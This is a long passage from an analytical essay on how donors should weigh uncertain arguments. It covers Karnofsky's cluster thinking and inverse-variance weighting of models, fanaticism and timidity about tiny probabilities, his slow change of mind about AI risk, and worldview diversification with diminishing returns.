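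A donor also needs to estimate the size of the error. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* recommends expressing every input to a model as a probability distribution and running the model many times. This method measures the uncertainty from the inputs, but not the chance that the model leaves out something important, which was Karnofsky's main worry.

### Combining several perspectives

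The 2011 argument weighed one claim against one prior. *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (Karnofsky 2014), a technical supplement to the essay on cluster thinking, treats each perspective as a separate model with its own estimate of an action's expected value. Here the standard error represents how far that estimate would probably move if someone corrected the model's mistakes and added what it leaves out. This quantifies robustness, and the donor combines the models' estimates by inverse-variance weighting.

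Suppose someone will win $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and another $100 if a business they know little about goes public, which they guess is 50% likely. Each chance has an expected value of $50. More thought might change the estimate for the business a great deal, but would hardly change the one for the coin. If most of this person's past investments have lost money, they have good reason to distrust their estimate for the business and almost no reason to distrust the one for the coin.

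Karnofsky also wanted to block an inference he had seen people make. They consider a charity that might save 10⁵⁰ lives, feel too unsure to put its chance of success below one in a million, and conclude that it saves 10⁴⁴ lives in expectation. Their uncertainty about the probability thus makes them very confident in the charity. In his framework, an estimate this uncertain covers such a wide range of values that it barely changes the donor's prior view of charities in general. He would gladly pay $1 for a reliable 10-in-N chance of saving N lives, however large N was, but he would not give $1 to a stranger on the street who merely promised to save them.

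He denied that this ruled out giving to prevent human extinction. He thought donors who got to know the people and the issues well enough could reasonably back a charity with a very small chance of success. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from AI, asked him to add that it thought the risk it worked on was probable.

### Rival models and overlapping ones

Beckstead tested the formula with a simple case in the comments on GiveWell's essay. One model estimates an action's value at 1,000 with a standard error of 10, and another estimates it at 10,000 with a standard error of 100. Inverse-variance weighting gives about 1,089. Beckstead thought the higher estimate should dominate, because on that model the value is almost certainly far above 1,000. Averaging the two estimates, with equal probability on each model, gives 5,500.

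Karnofsky replied that 1,089 was reasonable because the lower model rules out 10,000 much more strongly than the higher model rules out the lower estimate. He thought the case looks strange only because the two distributions hardly overlap. But 1,089 is almost 9 standard errors from the lower estimate and 89 from the higher one, so both models all but exclude it. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt drew the more natural conclusion that when two models with such narrow error ranges disagree this much, one of them is probably wrong.

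Inverse-variance weighting treats models as complementary, each giving an imperfect estimate of the same quantity, while Beckstead's average treats them as mutually exclusive, so that only one can be correct. Karnofsky accepted that Beckstead's method is right for mutually exclusive models, but he thought that real decisions more often involve complementary ones. Cotton-Barratt had already pointed out that neither view can be quite right, since no model is completely accurate.

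This choice matters because the cap exists only for complementary models. Without the cap, a model that a donor gives a 1% probability, and on which an action is worth a million, adds 10,000 to the expected value, and a claim ten times as large adds ten times as much. The donor with two advisers averaged their credences in this way, so the alarmed adviser dominated. If the advisers are estimating the same risk from different evidence, the less reliable estimate deserves less weight. If they hold rival accounts of how advanced AI would behave, and one account is correct, probability theory gives no reason to limit the frightening account's influence except doubt that it is true. A commenter on *The best cause will disappoint you* made a related point about Karnofsky's appeal to forecasters, arguing that pooling the predictions of several models and then maximizing expected value does not produce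 sandboxing, because the model with the most extreme stakes still dominates.

Complementary models are harder to combine when they overlap. Cotton-Barratt imagined a donor who has two models and then notices a slight variation on one of them. The variation adds almost no information, but it can change the answer. For example, if one model gives 10 and the other gives 0, each with a standard error of 1, the combined estimate is 5. Counting a near-copy of the first as a third independent model raises the estimate to 6.7.

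Another commenter, Colin Rust, supplied the correction. His formula uses a matrix V of the covariances between the models' errors, which measure how much the errors tend to vary together, and its inverse, W. The combined estimate is the sum of W_ij × e_j over all pairs of models, divided by the sum of all the W_ij. If the near-copy's error has a correlation of 0.98 with the original's and none with the other model's, the combined estimate falls back to 5.03. Rust added that this weighting has the smallest variance of any linear one, even if the errors are not normally distributed. Karnofsky agreed that tracking covariance was the best solution and added a note to the supplement. To use the formula, someone must still estimate how strongly the errors in, for example, expert opinion and a charity's track record are correlated, and donors have little to base that on.

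### Medians reported as expected values

Karnofsky's *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"* (2014) applies the method to an investor, Alice, who is thinking of putting $1,000 into a friend's plan for a smartphone operating system. She calculates that the stake is worth $20,000, though she could imagine anything from $20 to $20 million. An estimate based on the record of similar investors is $1,454, and one based on two friends' opinions is about $500. Jacob Steinhardt, who designed the probability distributions, combined them by taking their geometric mean, which means multiplying the three probability densities at each possible value, taking the cube root and rescaling. He chose this method so that a new fact included in all three models would count once, not three times.

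The supplement said that a nearly flat distribution, expressing almost total ignorance, would leave the others nearly unchanged when combined with them. Cotton-Barratt showed that this is true of multiplying distributions but false of taking their geometric mean. The geometric mean of a distribution and a flat one is the square root of the original, rescaled, which moves probability toward the extremes and can raise the mean without limit. Steinhardt accepted the correction. The supplement had originally multiplied the distributions, and the passage was mistakenly left unrevised when the method changed.

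Cotton-Barratt also noticed that the results, presented as expected values, were medians. The true value is equally likely to be above or below the median, but a few very large possible values can raise the mean, or expected value, far above it. Karnofsky added a disclaimer and published the means in the comments, labelled only as a "first" and a "second" alternative to the original case. Readers can tell which alternative is which by comparing the medians.

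| Alice's own calculation | Median of the combination | Mean of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| As originally described | $960 | $5,289 |
| Wildly more optimistic and more uncertain | $896 | $5,310 |
| More robust | $6,569 | $11,674 |

Cotton-Barratt mixed up the two alternatives and wrote that the wildly optimistic version had more than doubled the mean. That version raised the mean by $21, while the more robust version doubled it. Karnofsky was therefore right to reply that robustness mattered more than optimism on either measure.

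Alice's decision, however, depends heavily on whether she uses the medians or the means. By the medians, she should expect to lose money unless her calculation is robust, but by the means, which a risk-neutral investor would use, she should expect to multiply her money at least fivefold in all three cases. Karnofsky said that the means were unrealistically high because he and Steinhardt had chosen distributions with extremely fat tails, to forestall the complaint that their results depended on thin tails. In Alice's own calculation, for example, the mean value of her stake is $156 billion, although she imagined the whole company selling for $20 billion.

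## What the limit does to large stakes and unconventional conclusions

Limiting the weight of uncertain arguments protects a donor from inflated claims, but it also reduces the influence of true ones. It does the most harm when the stakes are large, and it puts ideas that sound strange at a disadvantage.

### A much larger universe

In the comments on GiveWell's essay, Robert Wiblin imagined a donor who believes that nothing exists beyond the solar system. The donor is comparing a charity that makes space colonization more likely with one that helps people but has no effect on colonization. The solar system is vast, so the space charity scores five out of five for potential impact, but it still comes second overall. Then scientists discover 100 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, which makes the universe 10²² times larger than the donor thought. The space charity already had the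 maximum score, so the donor makes the same choice by about the same margin.

This is scope insensitivity, a failure to respond to how much is at stake. Wiblin conjectured that cluster thinking improves the typical result but may lower the average one, because it fails less often but fails when the most is at stake. Suppose a funder makes 100 decisions. In 99 of them the limit saves ten lives by preventing a mistake, and in the other it makes the funder miss a chance to save 10,000. The limit helps in 99 of the 100 decisions, but the net result is 9,010 fewer lives saved. Wiblin also saw the opposite danger in using only sequence thinking, which leaves people vulnerable to Pascal's mugging.

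Karnofsky replied that both styles only approximate ideal reasoning, and that an ideal reasoner maximizing expected value might also leave the decision unchanged. He denied that cluster thinking accepts worse results on average in exchange for better results in the typical case. The drunk who thinks of jumping off something high, for instance, is making a mistake, not taking a gamble that usually fails but pays off on average.

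Karnofsky's first answer works if the larger number comes from the charity's unreliable model, because it may only reflect a larger error. In Wiblin's case, the larger number comes from an astronomical discovery. The discovery multiplies the good colonization could do, so it should also widen the range of values the donor considers possible. If the claim, its error and the spread of the prior all grow by a factor of 10²², Karnofsky's formula makes the adjusted estimate grow by the same factor. The donor needs some reason not to widen the prior, such as doubt that people could ever reach the other galaxies.

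Real charities also differ less clearly in value than Wiblin's hypothetical ones. Carl Shulman commented that gaps of many orders of magnitude often appear because people count the largest possible gains, such as effects on future generations, for one cause but not another. Karnofsky agreed that making the most ambitious case for every cause would narrow the gaps, but thought guesses about, say, the long-run effects of bednets could still decide the result.

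Karnofsky took up the largest stakes in GiveWell's *The moral value of the far future* (2014). The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that so many people could one day live in space that the mere possibility outweighs every other moral concern. Karnofsky found no obvious flaw in this argument but gave it limited weight because it relies on speculation about the distant future. He also doubted that placing an enormous value on the future, rather than a large one, would change what a donor should do. He thought that people who took solid opportunities to do some good, such as those who developed the steam engine, had helped later generations more than people who acted on speculative arguments about the future. If he is right, the limit does little harm in practice. But his evidence is an impression of history, and it doesn't help a donor who has found a case where the two approaches favor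 different charities.

### A possible meltdown

Beckstead's example involves smaller numbers. Someone at work can imagine a way an action would cause a nuclear meltdown, but refusing would be weird, rude and against company policy. Beckstead wanted a method that lets this person refuse, however uncertain the argument is.

Karnofsky clarifies that certainty sets only the maximum weight of a perspective, which resolves this case. The rudeness is certain but hardly matters, so even a limited worry about a meltdown can outweigh it. The case is harder if refusing would cut the power to a hospital and certainly kill ten patients. The limit then stops an imagined danger from outweighing the patients' lives, but it would also stop a real one.

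Karnofsky generally advises making the argument less uncertain, which here might mean inspecting the reactor. He similarly told Wiblin that cluster thinkers can avoid scope insensitivity if some people explore the ideas with the highest stakes and strengthen the case for them. This approach requires enough time and available facts, and somebody must fund the exploration before the argument is strong enough to justify spending much money on it.

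### What it costs to refuse long shots

Philosophers have studied the extreme version of this problem. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) describes a donor choosing how to spend $2,000. Spending it on malaria nets would certainly prevent one death. Spending it on research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter, would have a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough payoff is better than a certain modest one, even if the large payoff is finite. More precisely, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that V with probability ε is better than v for certain.

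Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson gives that reaction little weight, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to avoid such conclusions. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a 99.8% chance of 100 years. Each further swap also multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by a thousandth of its value. Every swap looks excellent, but the person accepts 50,000 of them and dies that night, having had less than one chance in 10²¹ of living 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

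Beckstead and Thomas call someone who would take the last ticket over the first reckless, which is nearly the same as fanatical. Someone is timid if they refuse one of the swaps however many years the devil adds. The only alternative to being reckless or timid is to deny transitivity, the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Timidity usually involves a ceiling on how good an outcome can be. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life come very close to this ceiling, and a timid person faces a coin toss that gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The person would refuse to raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years if this added one second to the misery. A ceiling can also make a choice depend on events that nobody can affect. If enough good things happened in remote galaxies long ago, the world is already near the ceiling, and rescuing hundreds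 of millions of people from extreme poverty would have only trivial value. Wilkinson makes a similar argument about what happened in ancient Egypt, and later defended it in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* against two recent critics. Ignoring all probabilities below some threshold does not require a ceiling, but it makes an imperceptible change in probability near the threshold matter more than any number of lives.

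Recklessness also has problems. Given some weak assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost sure that an infinite payoff is impossible but still spend nearly everything looking for one, when they could have built a utopia. Being unsure which theory is right may not avoid this problem. If people apply expected utility theory to their moral uncertainty, and prefer an option whenever every theory they find possible recommends it, any credence in a reckless theory makes them reckless.

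### Whether these results apply to uncertain arguments

These proofs take the probabilities as given. A ceiling on value applies however good the evidence is, but a limit on arguments depends on the evidence. Karnofsky had no objection to long odds that were reliable. The devil states the odds and keeps his word, so a cluster thinker has no reason to distrust them and could accept every swap. Beckstead and Thomas also suggest that recklessness may look worse than it is because people offered such odds in real life would suspect a trick or doubt their evidence.

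A donor can therefore be reckless about reliable odds and refuse to pay Pascal's mugger without contradiction, as long as their doubts lower their estimate of how much good the payment would do, as in Karnofsky's mathematical models. The donor is then maximizing expected value, so the arguments against timidity don't apply.

GiveWell's essay describes a different limit, which reduces the weight of an uncertain argument without changing the donor's credences. Suppose a shaky argument persuades a donor that an action has a 10% chance of saving a million lives, and the argument's weight is already at the limit. If the donor learns that the action might save a billion lives instead, the argument gets no more weight, so the donor would not give up a certainty of saving even one life to get the larger possible benefit. This timidity has the same drawbacks as before whenever the odds are uncertain.

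Weighing verdicts can also break transitivity. Suppose a donor compares three charities two at a time and gives equal weight to three perspectives. The ranking is A, B, C by expert opinion, B, C, A by track record, and C, A, B by calculation. A ranks above B on two of the three perspectives, B above C on two, and C above A on two, so the donor's preferences form a cycle even though each perspective is consistent. Adding up scores instead of counting verdicts would prevent this, but if the scores have a maximum, the donor is timid again.

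### How the method favours what is normal

When a donor practises regression to normality by counting "what seems normal is good" among the perspectives, one perspective directly favours the status quo. Expert opinion and track records often favour it too, because only established approaches have had time to persuade experts and build a record. An unconventional proposal may be supported only by an argument, and the method limits the influence of uncertain arguments.

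Cluster thinking also has no rule for which outside views to count, so the person using it must choose. A donor who compares warnings about AI with failed prophecies of doom will find the warnings easy to dismiss. Coefficient Giving's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, from May 2016, compares advanced AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Those two upheavals happened within about 10,000 years, one of them in the last 300, so another would not be unprecedented. A cluster thinker who includes this comparison has less reason to discount claims about AI for being strange.

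Karnofsky admitted that regression to normality "can encourage conformism with highly problematic beliefs". He thought most people do far too much of it, though he often felt effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, do too little. His comparisons with drunks and amateur investors support caution in people who have reason to doubt their judgement. But they do not show that conventional moral views are right. A cautious person in a society that accepts slavery would give weight to the view that slavery is fine.

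### Karnofsky's change of mind about AI

Karnofsky's own history with AI risk, which he described in 2016 in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, shows the harm this bias can do. In 2007 he learned about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible in principle and would not necessarily share human values. But he felt unqualified to judge MIRI's ideas, so he looked at who supported them. Few people with relevant expertise did, and many of the people he spoke to found the ideas silly. He treated the lack of endorsements as the most important fact about MIRI and inferred that experts probably had strong counterarguments, though he did not know what they were.

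By 2012 he thought he had found one. MIRI seemed to assume that future AI systems would be agents that pursue goals, when they might be tools that people use.

He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked on AI. Researchers seemed uninterested in the risks, or afraid of looking unserious, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing them. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, his book about these risks. Karnofsky would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it, but it received a lot of positive attention, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem. Karnofsky saw no researcher use his argument about tools, and progress in machine learning made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools. After a conference in early 2015, he concluded that the strong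 hidden counterarguments did not exist. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) writes that no mainstream field is "the locus of relevant expertise" on these risks. The experts' silence was therefore very weak evidence about them.

This took about eight years, and Karnofsky changed his mind partly because the idea had become more respectable. By then he was worried that the developments that convinced him had also convinced others, leaving less for a new funder to do. Donors who wait for favourable outside views will often have this problem, because those views tend to improve for everyone at once. He investigated the concern in 2015 and decided that the cause was still outstanding. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, which argues for making it a priority, describes the work as "a risk worth taking" and disclaims confidence about how the future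 will go.

In defence of cluster thinking, it can be said that Holden Karnofsky changed his mind about AI risk because he learned that one of his outside views was much weaker than he had thought, not because somebody claimed that the stakes were higher. He then gave that view less weight. He was already moving in this direction in June 2014, when he published his essay on cluster thinking and also wrote that people were probably neglecting AI risk without good reason. His mistake had been to treat the experts' silence as a considered verdict. Cluster thinking does not require this, but it is an easy mistake for someone who relies on expert opinion.

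Some of his acquaintances thought he was simply rejecting ideas that sounded absurd. He conceded that this may have been a factor, even a major one, although he had watched for it. His conscious reasons for suspicion were that the conclusions were extreme, the arguments seemed thin, and the people making them had accomplished little.

Afterwards he resolved to spend more time investigating strange but important ideas and to treat a lack of endorsements as weaker evidence against them. He still refused to bet on ideas he had not investigated much. He had also become more open to simple arguments with surprising conclusions, partly because he had read history. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, for example, used fairly simple logic to argue for the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women and the decriminalization of homosexual acts, conclusions that many of his contemporaries found repugnant.

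However, we may remember Bentham because he was right and forget many people who reasoned the same way and were wrong. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* describes a similar change of mind about AI, but calls it one of the "rare cases" in which a bold claim looked more probable on further examination. Karnofsky was too slow to accept one important idea, but judging whether he was too sceptical in general would also require counting the strange ideas he was right to reject.

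### Yudkowsky's case against deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, objects to this kind of deference more broadly. His book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) attacks "modest epistemology", roughly the view that people should rarely trust their own reasoning over that of experts or the majority. He agrees with Karnofsky that amateurs should not expect to outguess the stock market, but he argues that an obvious error can last for years where nobody gains by correcting it. Yudkowsky had sided with economists who thought the Bank of Japan was keeping money too tight, and he took the country's growth after the bank changed course in 2013 as confirmation. He argued that the bank's officials had little personal incentive to get the policy right, and that he did not need to know more economics than they did as long as he could tell which economists were making sense.

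He also answers arguments like the one about the drunk. People who are dreaming often don't notice that they are dreaming, but people who are awake can still know that they are awake. By the same reasoning, sober people need not limit themselves to what would be safe for drunks.

Looking at AI researchers' incentives might have helped Karnofsky in 2007. They had little to gain from studying distant dangers and could lose standing by taking them seriously, so their silence was weak evidence that the dangers weren't real.

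The best reply is that an institution's failings do not show that a particular outsider can do better. Cranks can also explain why the experts are wrong, and they feel just as clear-sighted as anyone else. A few successes picked by the outsider are poor evidence, because the relevant measure is how often the outsider was right across all their disagreements with experts. Gregory Lewis, in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), recommends keeping track of two credences, one based on a person's own reasoning and another that also takes account of what other people think. People can argue from the first, so new ideas still get discussed, but act on the second. This resembles Karnofsky's advice to explore with sequence thinking and decide with cluster thinking.

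Lewis's advice is easier to follow when it is clear whose opinions should count. On AI risk, Karnofsky had decided that nobody clearly qualified as an expert. A funder's decisions also affect which ideas people can afford to develop, so a funder that always acts on the prevailing view may prevent the research that would change it. Karnofsky's willingness to bet on a few ideas he expected to be flawed partly remedies this.

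### Many reasons or a rationalization

It can be hard to tell whether a cluster thinker has weighed many perspectives or is just defending a conclusion. Karnofsky noticed that intelligent cluster thinkers sometimes give a single unconvincing reason when asked to explain a belief. He suspected that some of them were weighing many outside views they could not easily put into words. Helen Toner, who later served on OpenAI's board, commented that this looks very similar to rationalization, in which someone whose argument fails produces another. She asked how to tell the difference.

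Karnofsky answered that it is often difficult and that he makes mistakes in both directions. Until he has enough information to decide, he gives the person's view an intermediate amount of weight. Beckstead was at least as worried about fooling himself. Someone with ten arguments can lose one and fall back on the other nine, and critics rarely have the patience to refute several at once. He recommended that cluster thinkers re-examine their remaining arguments whenever one is seriously weakened. This makes sense because the same person chose all ten, so one bad choice is some evidence against the others.

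Karnofsky agreed about the danger. He thought sequence thinking carries it too, since people can often adjust their guesses to reach whatever conclusion they like, but that its transparency makes the problem easier for critics to catch.

His argument about AI tools fits Toner's description uncomfortably well. He had doubted MIRI for years because experts did not endorse it, and only later settled on the argument as a likely explanation for their silence. But when the reaction to *Superintelligence* undermined that explanation, he looked for another and also reconsidered what the silence meant, as Beckstead would have advised.

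## Why split money across worldviews

Cluster thinking still ends in a single verdict. A funder that puts all its money behind a wrong verdict has no other grants that might do good, and Karnofsky's years of doubt about AI risk suggest that such a mistake can last for years. Worldview diversification lets the funder support several worldviews without choosing one, though people who hold one of them may think most of the funder's other grants are a waste.

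### What goes into a worldview

In his 2016 essay, Karnofsky writes that the beliefs in a worldview are sometimes very hard to disentangle. Two donors may both be total utilitarians, who want as much well-being in the world as possible, and accept that most of the well-being at stake lies in the far future. One funds work against global catastrophes, while the other thinks nobody can predict how a grant will affect the far future and so funds improvements that people can measure today. A donor who isn't a utilitarian may support the same improvements out of a special duty to living people who suffer unjustly.

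Suppose research showed that long-range forecasts are more reliable than most people think. A utilitarian who had doubted them might switch to preventing catastrophes, but a donor with special duties would have no reason to. Answering one factual question therefore resolves only part of a disagreement between worldviews.

The worldview most likely to be true is not always the best one to act on. Karnofsky imagines a worldview that has only a 20% chance of being correct, but if it is correct, following it would do more than 100 times as much good as following any other. He uses "best guess" to mean the worldview a funder expects to do the most good by following.

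### Hens and malaria nets

Karnofsky begins with the case for backing only the best guess. GiveWell estimated at the time that the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets, could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at food companies spared over 200 hens from cages for each dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life.

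Someone who values a year of hen life as much as a year of human life should conclude that the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the nets. Someone who values the human year 10 to 100 times as much should still conclude that the campaigns do 100 to 1,000 times as much good. If hens do not suffer in a morally relevant way, the campaigns do no good. The two causes do about the same good per dollar only if a year of human life is worth roughly 10,000 years of hen life, and Karnofsky thought it unlikely that the true ratio would fall in such a narrow range.

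Diversifying looks like a mistake if one worldview is much better than the rest in expectation. Even a 1% chance that a worldview is 10,000 times better than its rivals makes it about 100 times better in expectation. Karnofsky noted that adjusting both estimates for their unreliability would narrow the gap, but he could not say by how much. And because he favoured risk neutrality, he could not defend splitting the money as a way to reduce risk.

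### Ten worldviews with diminishing returns

His defence depends on two conditions. The first is deep uncertainty. He could imagine that, even without new facts, thinking more intelligently would show him that any one of several worldviews was the best to act on, partly because intelligent people understand the arguments for each and still reject it. The second is strongly diminishing returns. His rough guess was that once a cause such as farm animal welfare or AI risk had tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much. He made an exception for causes such as cash transfers to the global poor, which can absorb far more money with little loss of effect.

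Suppose a funder has ten units of money and ten worldviews to choose from. The first unit does 5 units of good if spent on the best worldview and 1 if spent on any other. Because returns diminish, spending all ten units on the best worldview only doubles the good done, from 5 to 10. Spending one unit on each worldview does 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, which is 40% more, even though nine-tenths of the money goes to worldviews that look one-fifth as good.

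Karnofsky compares only these two extremes, and the funder can do better than either. If ten times the money always does twice the good, an amount m does good in proportion to m^0.301, since 10^0.301 is 2. In the best split, the last dollar does the same amount of good in every worldview, because otherwise moving a dollar would do more good. For a worldview that is k times as good as the others, the last dollar does good in proportion to k × m^(−0.699). This is equal across worldviews when each gets money in proportion to k^1.43. A worldview five times as good as the others should then get ten times as much money as each of them, or about 53% of the total.

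| How many times better the leader is | Good done, all on the leader | Good done, even split | Good done, best split | Leader's share of the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 14 | 15.7 | 53% |
| 9 | 18 | 18 | 22.6 | 72% |
| 100 | 200 | 109 | 201.7 | 98.8% |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,009 | 20,000.2 | 99.998% |

Once the leader is more than nine times better than the rest, an even split does less good than backing the leader alone. If the leader is 10,000 times better, the best split of $100 million gives each of the other nine worldviews $189. They get that much only because the curve makes the first dollar spent on any cause extremely productive, but a real programme can do nothing with $189.

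The gain from splitting also depends on the number of worldviews. 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, a 2021 podcast episode with an Open Philanthropy researcher, discusses the three broad worldviews that Open Philanthropy came to work with. With three worldviews and a leader five times better than the other two, the leader should get 83% of the money. The best split then does only 14% more good than backing the leader alone, compared with 57% more when there are ten worldviews. The argument doesn't determine how finely a funder should divide the possible worldviews, so part of the gain depends on how the funder chooses to count them.

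### Worldviews that surprise

In a footnote, Karnofsky adds the possibility of large mistakes. One of the ten worldviews is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing, but nobody knows which ones. An even split is sure to include the outstanding worldview and does at least 1,008 units of good. Putting everything on the apparent leader has a 10% chance of picking the outstanding worldview and a 10% chance of picking the worthless one, so it does 208 units in expectation. Diversifying now does nearly five times as much good as backing the apparent leader, up from 1.4 times.

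The advantage of splitting grows because the surprise removes almost all of the leader's lead. A risk-neutral funder gains nothing from covering every possibility for its own sake. Every worldview now has the same 10% chance of being worth 1,000, so the first unit spent on the leader does 104 units of good in expectation, and the first unit spent on any other does 100.8. Ten nearly equal options with steeply diminishing returns are the ideal case for an even split. Without diminishing returns, spending everything on the leader would still do more good in expectation, 1,040 units compared with about 1,011 for an even split.

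The footnote also assumes that a surprise is worth the same whichever worldview it occurs in. If a surprise instead multiplied a worldview's apparent value by 1,000, the leading worldview would still be five times as good as the others in expectation, and the advantage of the even split would fall back to 1.4. Uncertainty strengthens the case for diversifying only if it brings the worldviews' expected values closer together. It would not do so for a funder who thinks that speculative causes have both the highest estimates and the most room for a very large surprise.

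### Still one set of credences

So far the funder is maximizing expected value with a single set of credences, as the donor with two advisers did in the opening example. That donor's average was 80,400 expected lives saved for AI safety and 20,000 for health. Suppose each figure is the result of spending the whole $100 million on that cause, and that both causes have Karnofsky's diminishing returns. The best split then gives AI safety 88% of the money and saves about 87,900 expected lives. Health gets the other 12% only because the first few million dollars spent there are so productive.

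The split is also as vulnerable to large numbers as before. If the alarmed adviser persuades the donor to count future generations, and this makes preventing the catastrophe 100 times as valuable, the health programme's share drops from $12 million to less than $19,000. Diminishing returns slow this shift but do not limit the influence of an uncertain claim as sandboxing does.

The case for diversifying therefore depends mostly on Karnofsky's judgement that the plausible worldviews are in the same ballpark, even though his own figures for hens and nets differ by a factor of 100 or more on many plausible assumptions. Anyone who accepts that judgement has a good reason to diversify, but there is almost no reason to do so if you trust the calculation enough to believe in a factor of 1,000.

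The advantage of animal welfare may have been smaller than it looked. In 2023 Emily Oehlsen, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in global health and wellbeing, replied to a critic who put it at about 1,000 to 1. Her team estimated that the gap for the next dollar was within a factor of ten, which she considered well within the margin of error. The 2016 figure for hens had come from a quick calculation based on the first successful campaigns, and Open Philanthropy had since funded many of the strongest opportunities. The funder also gave animals less moral weight than the critic did. Diminishing returns had thus narrowed the gap somewhat, as Karnofsky expected, although the moral weights were still largely a matter of judgement.

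Oehlsen added that Open Philanthropy had not decided whether to try to make its last dollar do as much good for animals as for people. A funder following the expected-value argument would have to try. On Karnofsky's curve, if the last dollar did ten times as much good for animals, the animal budget would have to grow about 27-fold relative to the human one to close the gap. Open Philanthropy was setting the two budgets separately, so it needed some other justification for the split.

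### A bargain behind the veil

One possible justification is to represent each worldview as a person. Karnofsky imagines people whose values differ so deeply that they would still disagree however much they learned. For example, some care about animals as much as about humans, and others don't care about animals at all. They negotiate before any of them knows how rich they will be. Good Ventures' shorter version of Karnofsky's essay compares them to friends with lottery tickets who agree that the winner will spend some of the money on what each of the others wants.

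Suppose there are ten such people, each with an equal chance of receiving all ten units of money, and the returns on money are the same as before. Without an agreement, the winner spends everything on one cause and gets 2 units of what they value, so each person expects a tenth of that, or 0.2. If they agree to split the money evenly, everyone is sure to get 1. The winner gets 1 instead of 2, but the other nine each get 1 instead of nothing.

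Each person in this bargain compares only different amounts of what they themselves care about, so no one has to compare hens with children, and no one gets a larger share by claiming enormous stakes. A worldview that, by its own measure, offers 10,000 times as much good as the others still gets the same one unit. The bargain limits the influence of claimed stakes on a budget, as sandboxing does on a decision, whereas maximizing expected value under a single set of credences does not.

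An agreement to split the money still depends on diminishing returns, which don't apply equally to everyone. Someone who wants to give cash to the global poor could turn ten units of money into nearly ten units of good. If that person is risk-neutral, a one-in-ten chance of ten units is worth the same as one certain unit, so they gain nothing by agreeing. The others might have to offer them a larger share to join.

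It is also unclear which worldviews should be part of the agreement. People who love opera or cathedrals could use money for their causes too, and behind the veil they would bargain as hard as anyone. Karnofsky limits the agreement to worldviews that he and his colleagues find appealing. That is reasonable for a funder, but it means the funder has already used its own judgement to decide who gets to negotiate.

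### Whether an imaginary agreement binds anyone

The veil of ignorance comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own talents, tastes or convictions. In Karnofsky's version, the negotiators know what they value and are ignorant only of their future wealth. One objection to both versions is that nobody ever made the agreement.

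The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but learned on Tuesday that it was valuable. No court could fairly make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Dworkin's example of a racing bet is even closer to the friends with lottery tickets. Before the race, someone with a ticket on a longshot might gladly sell it for twice what it cost, but that doesn't make it fair to take the ticket for that price when the horse is about to win. By the same reasoning, Tuna and Moskovitz, who already have the money, are not obliged to share it just because they would have agreed to do so beforehand.

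Dworkin accepted that appealing to an imaginary agreement can draw attention to a separate reason for doing something. If poker players discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short, one of them may say that everyone would have agreed to abandon the hand. The real argument is that abandoning it is obviously fair, and that only someone with a winning hand would object. A funder has a comparable reason to share, because becoming rich does not make anyone's values more likely to be right. This reason supports some humility about one's own values, but it does not show that the poorer side deserves any particular sum.

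Cynthia Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, defends imaginary agreements more directly. She argues that Dworkin's objection concerns rules that someone wants to enforce, where actual consent seems to matter. Most moral duties don't depend on consent. Hardly anyone thinks that people must refrain from needlessly harming others only if they have agreed to. A philosopher can therefore work out people's duties by asking what they would agree to, without pretending that anybody made a promise.

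Her defence suits Karnofsky, who described what an ethical funder would do without proposing to force anyone to do it. But he still needs to show that bargaining in ignorance of one's wealth is a good way to discover duties. A committed utilitarian would deny this and say that the money should go wherever it does the most good, whatever the negotiators would have preferred. Karnofsky claims only that such agreements are generally a good heuristic, especially for someone who has no solid way to compare how much good different options do.

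The bargain also fits disagreements about values better than disagreements about facts. The two advisers in the opening example both want to save lives, but one is much further from the truth about AI. They might still agree to the bargain, since each expects their own cause to do more good. But if the sceptic later learned that the alarmed adviser had been right, the sceptic would wish the funder had ignored the bargain. When the disagreement is about values, new facts don't produce this regret, since someone who does not care about hens would not start to care by learning more about them.

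### Goods without a common scale

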